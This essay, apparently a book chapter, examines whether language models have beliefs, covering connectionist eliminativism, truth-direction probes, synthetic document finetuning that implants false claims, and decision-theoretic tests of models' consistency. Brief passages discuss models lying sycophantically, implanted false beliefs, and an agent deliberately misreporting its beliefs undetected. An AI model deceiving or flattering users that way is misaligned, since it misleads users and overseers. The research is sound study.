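To tell whether a control vector has changed one of a language model's beliefs, we would need to know what a belief looks like inside a neural network. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks contain nothing that could be a belief. Psychologists were then starting to use such networks as models of the human mind, an approach known as connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like these networks, which they left open, then beliefs no more exist than phlogiston does.

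### Henry's keys and Alice's errand

On their account, we assume in everyday psychology that beliefs are meaningful, functionally discrete states that help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call these assumptions *propositional modularity*. Fodor's test already requires meaning and causal powers, so only discreteness is new.

A person can gain or lose a discrete belief by itself. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The belief may still depend on background knowledge, since someone who had never heard of cars couldn't have it.

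Discrete states can also act separately. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office, so she goes there. The practical syllogism applies to both pairs of states, so we can't use it to determine which pair caused her to go. In everyday psychology, we assume that there is usually an answer. Perhaps she went today only to talk to her assistant, although she would have gone to send the e-mail if he had been away. Similarly, if Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, he may conclude that the butler is lying from either fact alone or from both.

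### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show what memory without discrete beliefs might be like. It has 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. Each input is a proposition encoded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs have fur", for example, is 11000011 00001111. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its connection weights, adds the results to a number called its bias, and converts the total into a level of activation. The output unit does the same with the four hidden activations.

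The training set had ten true propositions and six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". A standard learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

The belief that dogs have fur is hard to find in Network A. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network consists of 68 weights and 5 biases. The four inputs that stand for dogs are active in all six of the training propositions about dogs, so changing the weights on those inputs to remove the network's answer about fur would probably disturb its answers about paws and fleas. In older models of memory, each proposition has its own node, and a researcher can delete one without affecting the rest.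 The researcher can also ask whether the node for "Dogs have paws" was active when the system answered a question about fur. Ramsey and colleagues say that this question makes no sense for Network A.

They trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differ from Network A's in many places, and none of these differences can be identified as the added belief. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, as would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But these networks share no feature of their units, weights or biases that would support a generalisation. Ramsey and colleagues call them "a chaotically disjunctive set", and conclude that if our memories work like this, the people who believe that dogs have fur are not a psychological kind.

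The comparison shows less about adding a belief than it seems to, because training usually starts from random weights, and two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would probably differ in many places too. But this strengthens the point about kinds, since even networks that store exactly the same information need not share any weights.

### Patterns, dispositions and higher levels

Several critics thought Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which we can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so perhaps this one is the network's belief that dogs have fur.

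Ramsey and colleagues reply that a belief can't be a pattern of activation because beliefs last longer. You have presumably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. The critics could say that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all of Network A's dispositions, so it is unclear how one could be causally active while another is not, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such networks might store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed, which would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to the critics to find it.

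The output unit applies one set of weights to the four numbers in every hidden pattern, and the resulting sum is high for all ten true propositions and low for all six false ones. The true propositions therefore lie further than the false ones along a single direction in the four-dimensional space. Network A has no separate state for each belief, but this direction gives it something like a common mark of acceptance, whatever the proposition is about. It has this mark because its designers gave it a single output unit for that purpose. Their argument is therefore stronger against treating the belief that dogs have fur as a natural kind than against treating belief in general as one.

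*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* replies that the networks' similarities may appear only at a higher level of description. Quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary ideas about tables and chairs, but that doesn't show that tables and chairs don't exist. Likewise, in Fodor's example, monetary exchange is a kind only at a higher level. Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this reply by restricting their argument to networks that compete with other psychological theories. If a network only shows how the brain carries out processes that another theory describes, it gives no reason to doubt that beliefs exist. But the comparison with tables doesn't help with Alice, because a higher-level description vindicates what we ordinarily say about her only if, at that level, one of her desires caused her action and the other didn't.

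### Training a probe

A language model is a far larger network, and it has no output unit for marking statements true or false. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then changes these numbers, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last token's final list to predict the next token. If anything in these lists marks statements as true, researchers have to find it.

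A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on small open models, chiefly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. The procedure for one of their probes was this:

1. Take 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false.
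2. Give each statement to the model and record the 4,096 numbers at the final full stop in one layer. Subtract the average over the training statements, which leaves a list *h* for each statement.
3. Using 1,116 of the statements, find a list of weights *w* that makes σ(*w* · *h*) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here *w* · *h* is the sum of the numbers in *h*, each multiplied by its weight, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1.
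4. Test the probe on the other 478 statements.

The list *w* is called a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues measure its success by the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

The probe has no access to the words. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare probing to working out from a brain scan whether someone thinks a claim is true.

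If one direction worked for statements on every subject, it would resemble the belief box. A statement's position along *w* would show whether the model accepted it, and the other dimensions would encode its content, so the same attitude could combine with different contents. But the belief box holds Sydney's beliefs even while she is asleep, whereas the probe reads only a statement the model is processing at that moment. A truth direction would therefore be closer to a judgement than to a standing belief, for the same reason that a pattern in Network A wasn't a lasting belief about dogs.

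### Negations and wording

The first probes for truth generalized poorly. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy on statements that contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Marks and Tegmark then reported directions for truth that transferred between quite different sets of statements.

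*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that sees only a statement's wording. When both were trained on number comparisons and tested on translations from Spanish, the classifier's accuracy was 0.49 and the probes' was 0.97. This is strong evidence of something common to truths about numbers and truths about Spanish. But when both were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements, the classifier scored 0.00, and the probes scored 0.07 in a model with 13 billion parameters and 0.55 in one with 70 billion. A classifier that had learned which numbers come first in true "larger than" statements would get every "smaller than" statement wrong, and the 13-billion-parameter model's probe got nearly all of them wrong.

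*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. It tests this by training probes on affirmative statements about six topics and applying them to the negated versions, in models of increasing ability. Poulis and colleagues summarise the results as showing that probes transfer well across simple logical changes but less well to harder sets of questions.

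Their own experiments also show that the layer matters. The probe trained on statements about cities was almost perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 but did well by the middle layers. A probe would behave this way if it tracked an early direction that marked whether the city and the country go together. Paris and Australia don't, so the probe would label the negated statement false, although it is true. A probe can therefore be almost perfect on the kind of statement it was trained on and still track something other than truth.

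### Harder statements and direct questions

By layer 25 the directions generalize more widely. A probe trained on single sums, such as 37 + 15 = 52, scored 0.96 on statements about cities. But no probe did well on long calculations. One trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. The city probe also did much worse on statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, even though these depend only on the kind of facts it had classified well.

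Perhaps the model has no belief to find in these cases. Most people have no opinion about the three-step sum until they have worked it out, and a model that reads it once may be in the same position. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so we can't tell. For the five cities, however, a probe trained on that task scored 0.82, while one trained on pairs of cities scored 0.57. So the activations did contain information that a probe could read, but not in the direction learned from pairs.

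Asking the model whether a statement is correct also changes the result. Probes trained on bare statements often did worse when a question came first. For simple facts, their directions were almost at right angles to those of probes trained with the question. Differently worded questions gave similar directions. The model may process a claim differently when asked whether it is correct, much as people can understand a claim before deciding whether it is true.

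The right angles are weaker evidence than they look. In Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied appreciably along fewer than 100. Two directions can differ greatly in the dimensions that hardly vary and still sort statements in the same way. Ying and colleagues therefore compare directions *a* and *b* by

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)),

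where Σ describes how the test activations vary together. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The drops in performance that Poulis and colleagues found are harder to dismiss.

### What the general direction marks

Ying and colleagues tested probes in a 70-billion-parameter model on five kinds of statement: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. Two of the kinds raise a doubt about whether the probes found a belief box. One fictional truth is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor, which readers of Tolkien generally don't believe happened. One ethical "truth" is "I told the jury the correct information", and the model has no information about whether the unnamed speaker did. A direction that groups these with facts about boiling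 water may mark something broader than belief, such as fitting the context or being the approved answer.

The same probes were barely better than chance at detecting two kinds of lie. In the first, the model answered a science or mathematics question, then was asked it again by a user who claimed expertise and favoured a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted it as sycophantic lying if the model switched to the user's answer. But someone who hears that a mathematician disagrees may sincerely change their mind, without lying. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as the lie. The scores on these role-play cases fit neither a probe that tracked plain truth, which should have got them backwards, nor one that tracked what the user expected, which should have got them right.

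A probe trained on every kind of case at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain general truth directions alongside more specialised ones, and that probes trained on one subject simply miss the general ones. But a general direction of this sort needn't be a single state of the model. Suppose a network's activity has only two dimensions:

- True statements about cities are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0).
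- Honest answers to a user are at (0, 1) and dishonest ones at (0, −1).

A probe trained on cities learns the direction (1, 0), which scores every answer to a user at 0. A probe trained on both learns (1, 1), which scores everything true or honest at 1 and everything else at −1. This probe makes no mistakes, even though it only adds together two unrelated features of the network. The good transfer among the five kinds of statement suggests more overlap than in this toy case, but the toy case fits what Ying and colleagues found for sycophancy.

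### Implanting a fact

Instead of looking for a belief that a model already has, researchers can try to give it one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods:

- A prompt can simply tell the model that the claim is true.
- A "mechanistic" edit changes particular weights so that the subject of a claim leads to a new answer.
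- Synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other texts in which the claim is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

If the model believes the claim about cakes, the belief should affect its answers in tasks that don't mention the claim. Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompted models and models trained on documents usually answered as if the implanted claim were true, unless it was absurd. Editing the weights often changed one consequence of a claim but not others. These edits come close to changing one of Henry's beliefs and nothing else, so their failure fits what Ramsey and colleagues would expect. It may also just mean that the editing methods are still crude.

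Slocum and colleagues then told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues take this to show that prompting hadn't changed the underlying belief. But a prompted model's only evidence for the claim is the prompt, and a person who had heard something once might reasonably drop it when challenged, even if they had believed it.

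Training instilled absurd claims less firmly. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could describe this as two inconsistent fragments of memory, and Schwitzgebel as a case of in-between belief. In terms of the practical syllogism, the model combines the inverse cube law with the aim of solving a problem but not with the aim of finding mistakes.

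Ordinary truth probes on the network's activations usually classified implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents. A stricter test searched for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths, including truths implanted in the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible of those implanted by training on documents, such as false reports of recent events.

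Slocum and colleagues point out that a probe's ability to distinguish implanted claims from others doesn't show that the model disbelieves them. One of the strict probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented training documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the probe may have picked up the style of those documents.

### Four standards for one probe

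Because a probe can go wrong in so many ways, it helps to say in advance what would count as finding a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is more like a belief the better it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs fail for language models. We can offer a person a choice between a dollar if Paris is in France and a dollar if it isn't, and see which bet they take, but a language model can't receive the money. Tests such as writing the oven's code have since made models' behaviour more informative. We can apply Herrmann and Levinstein's standards to the layer 25 probe trained on cities.

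**Accuracy** requires the representation to be right where we expect the model to know the answer. The probe easily meets this standard. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that models can be wrong about some things, but they argue that if we attribute beliefs to a model, the true ones should help explain its success. This resembles Davidson's view of interpretation. The trouble is that many other properties coincide with truth on any list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

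Coherence would rule out some of these impostors. Rewording a claim shouldn't change the result, a claim and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and the method should work for logical combinations of claims. The probe handles "not" and "and" well at this depth, but it does badly on "exactly 2 of these five", which is also a logical combination of simple facts about cities. If we read its outputs as degrees of belief, the figures for a claim and its negation should also add up to 1. The published scores can't show whether those figures do, because the scores depend only on how the probe ranks statements. Coherence is not enough, since what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent.

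Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that one way of decoding should work across subjects. The probe trained on single sums suggests that arithmetic and geography overlap at this layer. They treat uniformity as a practical requirement that better methods might meet in other ways. For example, if researchers knew that more complex sentences needed a later layer, a method that used this rule could still be uniform. A model could also track truth piecemeal, in which case it would in some sense have beliefs but no single representation of them.

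The remaining standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it generates text, as a person relies on a belief. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the text their models generated, so their probe might meet the other three standards perfectly and still not have found a belief.

### Readable but not used

A network's activations can carry information that nothing later in the network depends on. Similarly, steam on a kitchen window is a good sign that the kettle has boiled, but wiping the glass won't stop the kettle. A probe shows only that some classifier outside the model can extract the information. Stich makes a similar point when he argues that nobody could identify a sentence in the belief box by examining a piece of brain in isolation.

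Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activations along it and observing the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true and shifted the activations from the "true" side towards the "false" side, or the reverse. Herrmann and Levinstein regard a systematic loss of accuracy under such changes as evidence that the model uses the direction. But answering "true" or "false" is a narrow task, and a belief should also affect what the model does in other tasks.

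They sketch a better test. A user is going out in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. We push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is some evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. We could extend the test with a user who *wants* to get soaked for a scene in a film. An unaltered model should advise against putting up an umbrella, but the altered model should not. A representation that passed both versions would combine with different aims as the practical syllogism requires. Knowing the aims would matter because a system trying to deceive us also does better with true beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein observe.

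In a simpler intervention, Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along directions specific to one subject, which made the model more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. Pushing along the general direction made performance slightly worse. They suggest that models may encode truth in general without using that encoding when they answer. We would expect this result if the general direction were only a sum of specialised ones, like (1, 1). The result isn't conclusive, because the model contains several general directions at right angles to one another, and pushing along one may leave the information in the others intact. Even so, the evidence for a belief's causal role is weakest for the general direction, which is the one that most resembles a belief box.

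### Logging a system's thoughts

Truth probes are one tool in a larger programme. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) argues that researchers should interpret AI systems' mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, desires and degrees of probability. We explain people mainly in terms of these attitudes, and Chalmers thinks they are likely to be central to explaining AI as well. The main challenge he sets is *thought logging*, building a system that records all of another system's relevant attitudes over time. The log might record in one entry that the system believed at a certain moment that the café was closed, and in another that it wanted to find a new venue.

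A truth probe does much less than this. Someone has to supply the statement about the café before the probe can score it, whereas producing a log would require finding the statement without help. The probe also covers only one attitude. To train a similar probe for desires, researchers would need examples of things the model wants and things it doesn't, and there is no equivalent of a list of settled facts to draw them from.

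Chalmers also considers sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recurring features without needing labels, and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. A feature for cafés isn't itself a thought about a café, and written reasoning may omit some of the model's thoughts. He also discusses philosophical methods, including those based on psychosemantics, the theory of what gives a mental state its content. A log will need such a theory, because we can find a feature that affects behaviour without knowing whether it is about cafés, closed doors or the word "café".

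How demanding the programme is depends on what a log entry means. If each entry has to name a separate cause, the log presupposes propositional modularity, and the log for a network like Network A would be empty. If an entry need only belong to the best interpretation of the whole system, the log could be accurate even if no part of the network corresponded to any entry.

### Starting from what people attribute

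People already talk about language models as if they believed things. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that this practice is a defeasible reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to the models. They compare a chatbot to a pen-pal we have never met. If years of letters would convince us that the pen-pal had a mind, they argue, it would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion only because the writer turned out to be a machine. They limit the argument to mental states that can be understood in undemanding terms, and urge more caution about conscious experience.

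There are two ways we might defeat the claim that a neural network has beliefs or other mental states. We might explain its behaviour by its causal history, without mentioning a mind, or we might find failures that count against the claim. A student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's probably doesn't understand arithmetic. Similarly, if a language model fails at a task that a certain ability should make easy, we should be less confident that it has the ability.

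Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think critics apply it too quickly. Models often miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. That would make the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People also fail in predictable ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", though they know it was Noah.

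If a truth direction fails to separate true from false answers to three-step sums, that doesn't show that the model has no beliefs about arithmetic. The belief might form later, or in a part of the network that a linear probe at the final token can't read. But if we explain away every such failure, no result could count against the claim that the model has these beliefs.

People say that a model believes the café is closed because this explains why it suggests another venue, warns a guest and changes the map. If we start from such everyday attributions, we would look for whichever state makes those responses change together. A direction that perfectly separates true from false statements but affects none of those responses would be the wrong kind of state, however easy it was to read.

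Ramsey and colleagues could accept that advice and draw a harsher conclusion from it. On their account, people who attribute beliefs also assume that each belief can act alone, so it would be a mistake to attribute beliefs to a network without separate causes. Grzankowski and colleagues want belief to be undemanding, and can say that ordinary speakers could give up this assumption. Alice's errand helps decide between these views. If it turned out that nothing in her head settled which of her two reasons had taken her to the office, few people would stop saying that she believed her assistant was there.

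## Whether language models act on the beliefs they report

If a language model believes that a café is closed, the belief should affect what it chooses as well as what it says. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network. They ask a model how likely something is, give it a decision that depends on that likelihood, and check whether its choice fits its answer. These experiments use decision theory's graded version of the practical syllogism, in which probabilities represent beliefs and utilities represent desires.

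### One choice in three wordings

Suppose a model reads the record of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and has to decide whether he should be screened for chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models decisions like this in three wordings:

- Screen the patient if the probability that he has the disease is at least 33.3%.
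- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing the disease (a false negative) costs twice as much as screening a healthy person (a false positive).
- Decide whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if he has the disease and loses 1 point if he doesn't.

Let *p* be the probability that he has the disease. In the second wording, the expected loss is 2*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it. Screening is better if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. The bet has an expected gain of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive under the same condition. So a model that chooses only by the stated payoffs should make the same choice all three times.

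If we replace the 2 with any number *r*, the threshold becomes 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20% when *r* is 4. A model that assigns a 25% probability to disease should therefore turn down the bet at 2:1 and accept it at 4:1. It should likewise switch from not screening to screening in the other two wordings. We used this method with the jug in Sydney's fridge.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of this sort in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then had the models bet at the market's odds. A model that considers an event more likely than the market does should bet that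 it will happen. But in every setting, each model bet on the side its forecast favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts in most cases.

Pal and colleagues offered the models bets on a fair coin at odds that implied a 25% or 75% chance of heads. All the models except Gemma 2 9B consistently picked the favourable side, so they weren't simply bad at betting.

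It is less clear that the forecasts expressed what the models believed. Pal and colleagues measured confidence in several ways. They asked for a number, compared the probabilities that the model gave to "T" and "F" as its next token, or, in other experiments, counted how often 100 sampled answers agreed. These measures can conflict. In one experiment, they told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models stuck more often to the answers they were more confident about. A score of 1 means that they always did, and −1 means the reverse. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when confidence was measured by agreement among samples and −0.89 when it was measured by next-token probability. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistencies they found may come from poor ways of measuring confidence.

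When Pal and colleagues changed the utility function the models were supposed to maximise, the direction of the bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90. The models may have been acting on a belief that their forecasts didn't reflect, or they may have been betting out of habit. The published betting prompt includes a worked example of a bet on "Yes" but none of a bet on "No", which might have tilted the models towards "Yes" whatever they believed.

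There is some evidence that the size of a model's bet reflects its confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a small pilot, models bet an invented currency on their answers. Answers backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and those backed by tiny bets were much less reliable. This shows that bet size tracks accuracy, but not that it agrees with a probability the model reports separately.

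### Two conditions that don't depend on what the model wants

A model told to maximise its winnings may not want to, so a bad bet might come from an unexpected desire. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this problem by testing reported probabilities without assuming any particular utilities. They gave a model a patient's details and asked for the probability that the patient had a certain medical condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same details and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

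Let θ be 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, let *p* be the reported probability, and let *a* be the action. One requirement is

*a* ⊥ θ | *p*,

which means that once we know the report, the action gives us no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports 30% for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom really are ill, and diagnoses 40 of them. If the report contains all the information about the outcome that the model used in acting, about 12 of those 40 should be ill, the same 30% as in the whole group. If 20 of them are ill, the model was acting on something it left out of its report.

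A model that reported random numbers and acted at random would meet this requirement, so Yamin and colleagues also require choices to shift systematically with the report. Let *u*(*a*, θ) be the utility of an action, and let *d*ₐ = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0), which is how much better the action is when the patient is ill. Let *q*ₐ(*p*) be the probability that the model takes action *a* when its report is *p*. Then, for any two reports with *p* < *p*′,

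Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ,

where the sums run over the available actions. In other words, as the reported risk rises, the model should move towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. This holds because an agent's mix of actions at *p* must be at least as good, by its own lights, as the mix it would choose at *p*′, and the other way round. If we add those two comparisons, everything cancels except (*p*′ − *p*) Σ [*q*ₐ(*p*′) − *q*ₐ(*p*)] *d*ₐ ≥ 0. The researchers don't need to know the utilities. They search for values of *d*ₐ, not all equal, that satisfy the inequality, and the model fails only if there are none.

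For the argument to work, the utility of an action can depend on whether the patient is ill but not on other details of the case. Otherwise we could explain any decision by inventing a desire of the model's to do exactly that for exactly that patient. This restriction is therefore a good answer to Rosenberg's charge of circularity.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four clinical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the requirement that the report contain all the outcome information. Adding the action to the report reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. Choices shifted with the reports as they should in nine combinations and clearly failed to in one, Llama on fever. The other six were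 borderline.

Passing both tests would show that the report orders cases correctly, but not that the number is right. A model that always reported half the probability it acted on would pass, because halving every number loses no information and keeps the order the same. Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to failing to refute the report than to proving that the model holds the belief, and that a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport without being caught.

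Failing the test isn't conclusive either. A model might act on a degree of belief but report it imprecisely, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Its actions would then carry information about the belief that its reports don't, so it would fail even though the same belief guided both its actions and its reports.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat each of a model's answers as a noisy sign of an underlying degree of belief, *z*, and ask whether a single value of *z* for each case can account for all of the model's answers and choices about that case.

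They tested nine models in three domains. In addition to kidney disease, these were games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments, for which the model had to predict which of two conditions would give the higher average. Each domain had 500 cases. For every case, the researchers asked for 16 outputs, each in answer to a separate prompt:

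- one numerical probability and two rougher judgements of likelihood
- one plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening
- twelve decisions with stated terms, made up of four thresholds, four bets and four ratios of costs

The equation for each decision is

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, *z*/(1 − *z*), and β must be positive. This requires the model to become more likely to screen, bet or vote as its degree of belief rises. The numbers α and β can differ between the 13 decisions, but *z* has to be the same for all 16 outputs. Without such restrictions the test would be empty, since a single number can encode any behaviour if we may decode it however we like.

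After fitting these equations to some of the cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from the three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate, and accuracy broadly rose with the models' general ability. Adding a second underlying number made no detectable difference. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined.

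A harder test was whether the predictions carried over to wordings and subjects that the equations had never been fitted to. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one equation for every decision with stated terms:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)],

where *t* is the threshold that the terms imply. Take the 2:1 bet, with a threshold of one third, and suppose α is 0 and β is 3. A model with a degree of belief of 50% would accept the bet 89% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 25% would accept it 23% of the time. The equation gives the same figures for the 33.3% threshold and the two-to-one costs. Smolin and Wilder fitted it to two wordings and predicted the third, fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. Predictions for the strongest models still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.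 For weaker models, they were considerably worse than before.

The weaker models erred systematically, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold, as if they were averse to gambling. Their answers still rose and fell together, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities. That may also explain part of what Pal and colleagues found, since they tested older models and relied on betting. But a dislike of bets is a matter of desire, and neither study can determine whether a model that declines a bet is less confident or more cautious.

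Smolin and Wilder acknowledge limits to what their results establish. They studied only one-off decisions about a single yes-or-no question, which are a small part of what people use language models for. A sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Even if the models can accurately be described as having beliefs, they may form those beliefs and respond to evidence by mechanisms quite unlike ours.

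The design also makes it fairly easy for a capable model to succeed. Every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could write down an estimate of 25%, compare it with the 33.3% in its instructions, and decline to screen. This still counts as acting on a belief, since people also work out decisions on paper. But the prompt also supplied the utilities, so the results are better evidence that models combine their own estimates with other people's aims than that they have stable aims themselves. *Incoherent Values?* looks for cycles in models' own preferences, such as choosing A⁺ over A, A over B, and B over A⁺, and concludes that they are not yet fully coherent. No utility function fits a cycle like that, so the graded syllogism would have no utilities to represent the model's desires.

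### A gap between belief and action

The studies so far take a model's words as evidence of its beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, also used probes. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a 9 × 9 grid where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step the model saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 of these decisions.

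Their probes estimated how likely the model took each possible state to be, where a state consists of a position, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. Call this decoded belief *q*. They then inferred how much the model valued each state, written *g*, by looking for values under which its actual moves would be likely. If *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that results from taking action *a* in state *s*, the belief-action gap is

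*R* = maxₐ′ E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*′))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))],

where E is the average over states, weighted by *q*. The gap is the expected value of the best move, given the decoded belief, minus that of the move the model made. It is zero when the model does what its decoded belief and inferred values recommend.

Okcu and colleagues measured the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions before it had reasoned, by forcing an immediate move, and again afterward. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268, but the entropy of the decoded belief, which measures how spread out it is over the possible states, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. The model seemed to act more in line with its beliefs while becoming less certain of them. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of reasoning doesn't come from making the model more certain of where it is. They think some failures come from how the model turns information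 into action.

However, part of the fall may be due to arithmetic. Suppose the agent is in one of two cells. In the first, going right is worth 3 and going up is worth 1. In the second, going right is worth 0 and going up is worth 2. The agent goes up.

| | Decoded belief 70% / 30% | Decoded belief 50% / 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected value of going right** | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| **Expected value of going up** | 1.3 | 1.5 |
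| **Gap when the agent goes up** | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent does the same thing and has the same values, but the gap disappears because its decoded belief is vaguer, which makes the two moves look equally good. So a smaller gap together with a vaguer belief doesn't by itself show that the model has become better at acting on what it believes.

The inferred values raise a similar doubt. Okcu and colleagues estimated them separately before and after reasoning, from the moves the model made in each condition. The values from before reasoning predicted 29.2% of moves in new states, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while those from after reasoning predicted 45.2%. If the values from before reasoning are inaccurate, some of the earlier gap is due to estimation error. Rosenberg's circle is harder to escape here than in the clinical tasks, because the researchers infer the desires from the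 behaviour they want to explain.

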